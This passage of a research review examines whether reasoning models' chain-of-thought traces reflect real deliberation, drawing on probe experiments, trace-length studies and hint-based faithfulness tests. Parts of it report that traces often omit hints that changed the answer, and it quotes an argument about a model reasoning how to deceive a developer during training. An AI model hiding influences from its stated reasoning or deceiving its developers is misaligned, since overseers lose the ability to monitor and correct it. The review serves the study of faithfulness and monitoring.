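| Random walls (unfamiliar) | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A rank correlation of 0.98 means that ranking the familiar mazes by trace length gives almost the same order as ranking them by difficulty. The Pearson correlation, which is sensitive to extreme values, is probably lower because a few traces were far too long. On unfamiliar mazes, the relationship disappeared.

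In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) gave 100 grids with no walls to a model trained in the same way. It found a valid path in only 5, and some of its traces reached the 32,000-token limit without producing a solution. The researchers conclude that trace length reflects how far a problem is from the training data rather than "thinking effort".

The evidence supports a narrower conclusion. The model trained on Wilson mazes solved none of the mazes with random walls and hardly any of the empty grids. The missing correlation between length and difficulty therefore comes almost entirely from failed attempts, and a model can be expected to write an arbitrary amount about a problem it can't solve. On mazes it could solve, length followed difficulty closely. That doesn't prove deliberation, though, because the model had learned to copy search records that were longer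 for harder mazes.

On average, large models write longer traces on harder problems, as DeepSeek-R1 did on MATH-500. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that steps proposing a hypothesis became more frequent as problems got harder and traces longer. But the relationship is loose, and training can change it. Ring-2.5-1T-Zero's smaller sister model, for example, grew wordier on questions it could already solve. A longer trace may still indicate a harder problem when both traces come from the same model, but length is a poor guide to difficulty when comparing different models.

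### Why an early answer doesn't prove a performance

Suppose a model's forced answer is right 90% of the time at the midpoint of its traces, and the second half is a check, like the one in earlier examples, that corrects 40% of wrong answers and makes 1% of right answers wrong. The check changes the answer in 4.9% of traces and raises accuracy by 3.1 percentage points. In the other 95.1%, the answer is the same at the midpoint and at the end, so each of those traces looks like a performance when viewed alone. The check is still worth making because the model cannot identify beforehand which traces need it.

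DeepSeek-R1's trace for an MMLU question about Python 3 includes this kind of check. The probe initially predicted option B, which would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38 the model considered how the two versions differ, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another option. Stopping at 90% confidence would have produced the wrong answer.

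Later text can also raise the probability of an answer without changing it. When Sullivan and Koller checked their own small models, the probability of the final answer kept rising towards the end of the trace in nearly all of them. A test that forces an early answer and records only the most likely option misses this rise. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) notes that an early answer matching the final one can show that the reasoning was unnecessary, but not whether it had any influence.

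Stopping the model early is a more practical test of what the later text contributes. *Reasoning Theater* reports in its abstract that stopping once the probe is confident saves up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, at similar accuracy. The paper's detailed results for DeepSeek-R1 differ somewhat. Stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of tokens on MMLU, and stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% on GPQA-Diamond, both while keeping 97% of the original accuracy. On MMLU, then, most of the text contributed only the last few percent of accuracy.

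Another objection is that a probe may detect the option a model is about to name rather than its final answer. Just before the model writes an option's name, its activations must contain the information needed to produce it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the two signals by training two probes at the same positions, one to predict the next option the model would mention and one to predict its final answer. They used a synthetic puzzle and looked at the token before the first mention of a wrong option, in traces that had not yet named the right one. For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next mention was right 96.6% of the time. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, hardly better than the 18.6% expected by chance.

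On these puzzles, the final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. It could be read with 18% accuracy sixteen tokens before it appeared in the conclusion, and with 86% accuracy one token before. A researcher who saw only the 86% figure could easily mistake a reading of the next word for evidence of a decision.

Han and colleagues then tried a setting much closer to that of Boppana and colleagues, with Qwen3-8B reasoning about MMLU questions and a probe that used the whole trace so far. This time the result reversed, and the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, compared with 23 for the next mention. The final-answer probe was still 40 points above its baseline at positions before the model had referred to any option. On questions that the model got wrong, it usually predicted the model's answer and rarely the correct one. Upcoming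 words therefore don't explain why answers to MMLU questions are readable so early. The two settings differed in too many ways to tell what reversed the result.

Even if a signal about the answer is real, the model may not use it yet. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* gives an example from addition. Probes could read from the activations whether a column received a carry. In 64 attempts, replacing those activations with ones from a problem with the opposite carry never made the model produce the answer that the new carry implied. The information may have been irrelevant to the output, or the replacement may have missed the place where the model used it.

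Li and colleagues obtained a positive result with a similar method. They removed the component of the activations that pointed towards the correct answer. In the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, this changed whether the answer was right on up to 55% of 20 ProsQA questions. The sample is small, and the figure is for the layer and intervention strength with the largest effect, but it suggests that some of these early signals influence the answer. Experiments like this are needed to tell whether the model has settled on an answer that a probe can read, because the probe's accuracy alone can't show it.

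### Is the text aimed at a reader?

None of these experiments varied the audience, so they provide no direct evidence for the third claim, even though the word "theater" implies an audience. Boppana and colleagues suggest an explanation that doesn't require one. An outcome reward tends to favor relevant, mostly true text because such text helps the model find the answer. The reward doesn't favor brevity or give the model a reason to announce an answer as soon as it has one. On this account, the delay that makes a trace look staged is a failure to communicate.

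DeepSeek chose a conversational style for DeepSeek-R1's example traces, so the impression of someone thinking aloud was partly created for readers. That style doesn't indicate whether the model is still working on the problem.

### What a reader can conclude from a trace

Many researchers read traces as explanations. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also treated it as a way to interpret the model. The best-known evidence against doing so comes from experiments in which researchers add a hint, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", select the cases where it changes the model's answer, and check whether the trace mentions it. According to *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), a 2025 study by Chen and others found that reasoning models mentioned the hints they had used only 25% to 39% of the time. So if a trace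 doesn't mention something, a reader can't conclude that it had no influence on the answer.

That figure may not apply to newer models. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 used such hints much less often than earlier Claude models, which made the tests less informative. The post *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* disputes that the method has stopped working.

A trace can omit some influences on the answer and still be useful. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that an influential 2023 paper by Turpin and others essentially tested a very simple hypothesis, that the question affects the answer only through the trace. Even if that hypothesis is false, the answer could still depend on both the question and the trace.

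Hints are also unusually easy to use without writing anything down. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* argues that the hint experiments provide little evidence about reasoning that takes many consecutive steps, such as working out how to deceive a developer during training. A model would have to write out such reasoning to do it at all.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) supports part of this argument with a theorem. The final pass through the model's layers is too short for a long chain of dependent steps, so a shallow computation must be able to get the answer from the question and the finished trace. If a problem requires many consecutive steps, the model has to do that work while it writes the trace. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the text is readable or that its words have their ordinary meaning. It also allows a good deal of short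 calculation that never appears in the text.

How useful a trace is as evidence therefore depends on how hard the task is for that model. When a model can answer at once, its trace reveals little about how it found the answer. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) proposes using early confidence to detect shortcuts, since confidence was high from the start when the model relied on one and rose gradually when it reasoned faithfully. But confidence is also high from the start when a model already knows the answer, as DeepSeek-R1 often did on MMLU. Measuring confidence also requires access to the model, so it can't be done from the text alone.

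When a model can't answer without its trace, the intermediate results are better evidence of deliberation. Scalena and colleagues compared different traces by GPT-OSS-20B for the same MATH-500 problem and found that they contained largely the same confident intermediate guesses (a median overlap of 0.71, where 1 means identical sets). Guesses that recur across traces are more likely to reflect how the model approaches the problem than to be performance.

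Even then, the text can be a poor guide to when the model reached its answer. Across 35 combinations of model and benchmark, Li and colleagues found that the logit lens and the text tended to agree less where writing a trace improved accuracy more (a correlation of −0.42). This relationship depended strongly on one benchmark, ProsQA, and was not significant when they used ranks. On ProsQA, the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answered 98.3% of questions correctly, but the two signals agreed on only 33% of steps.
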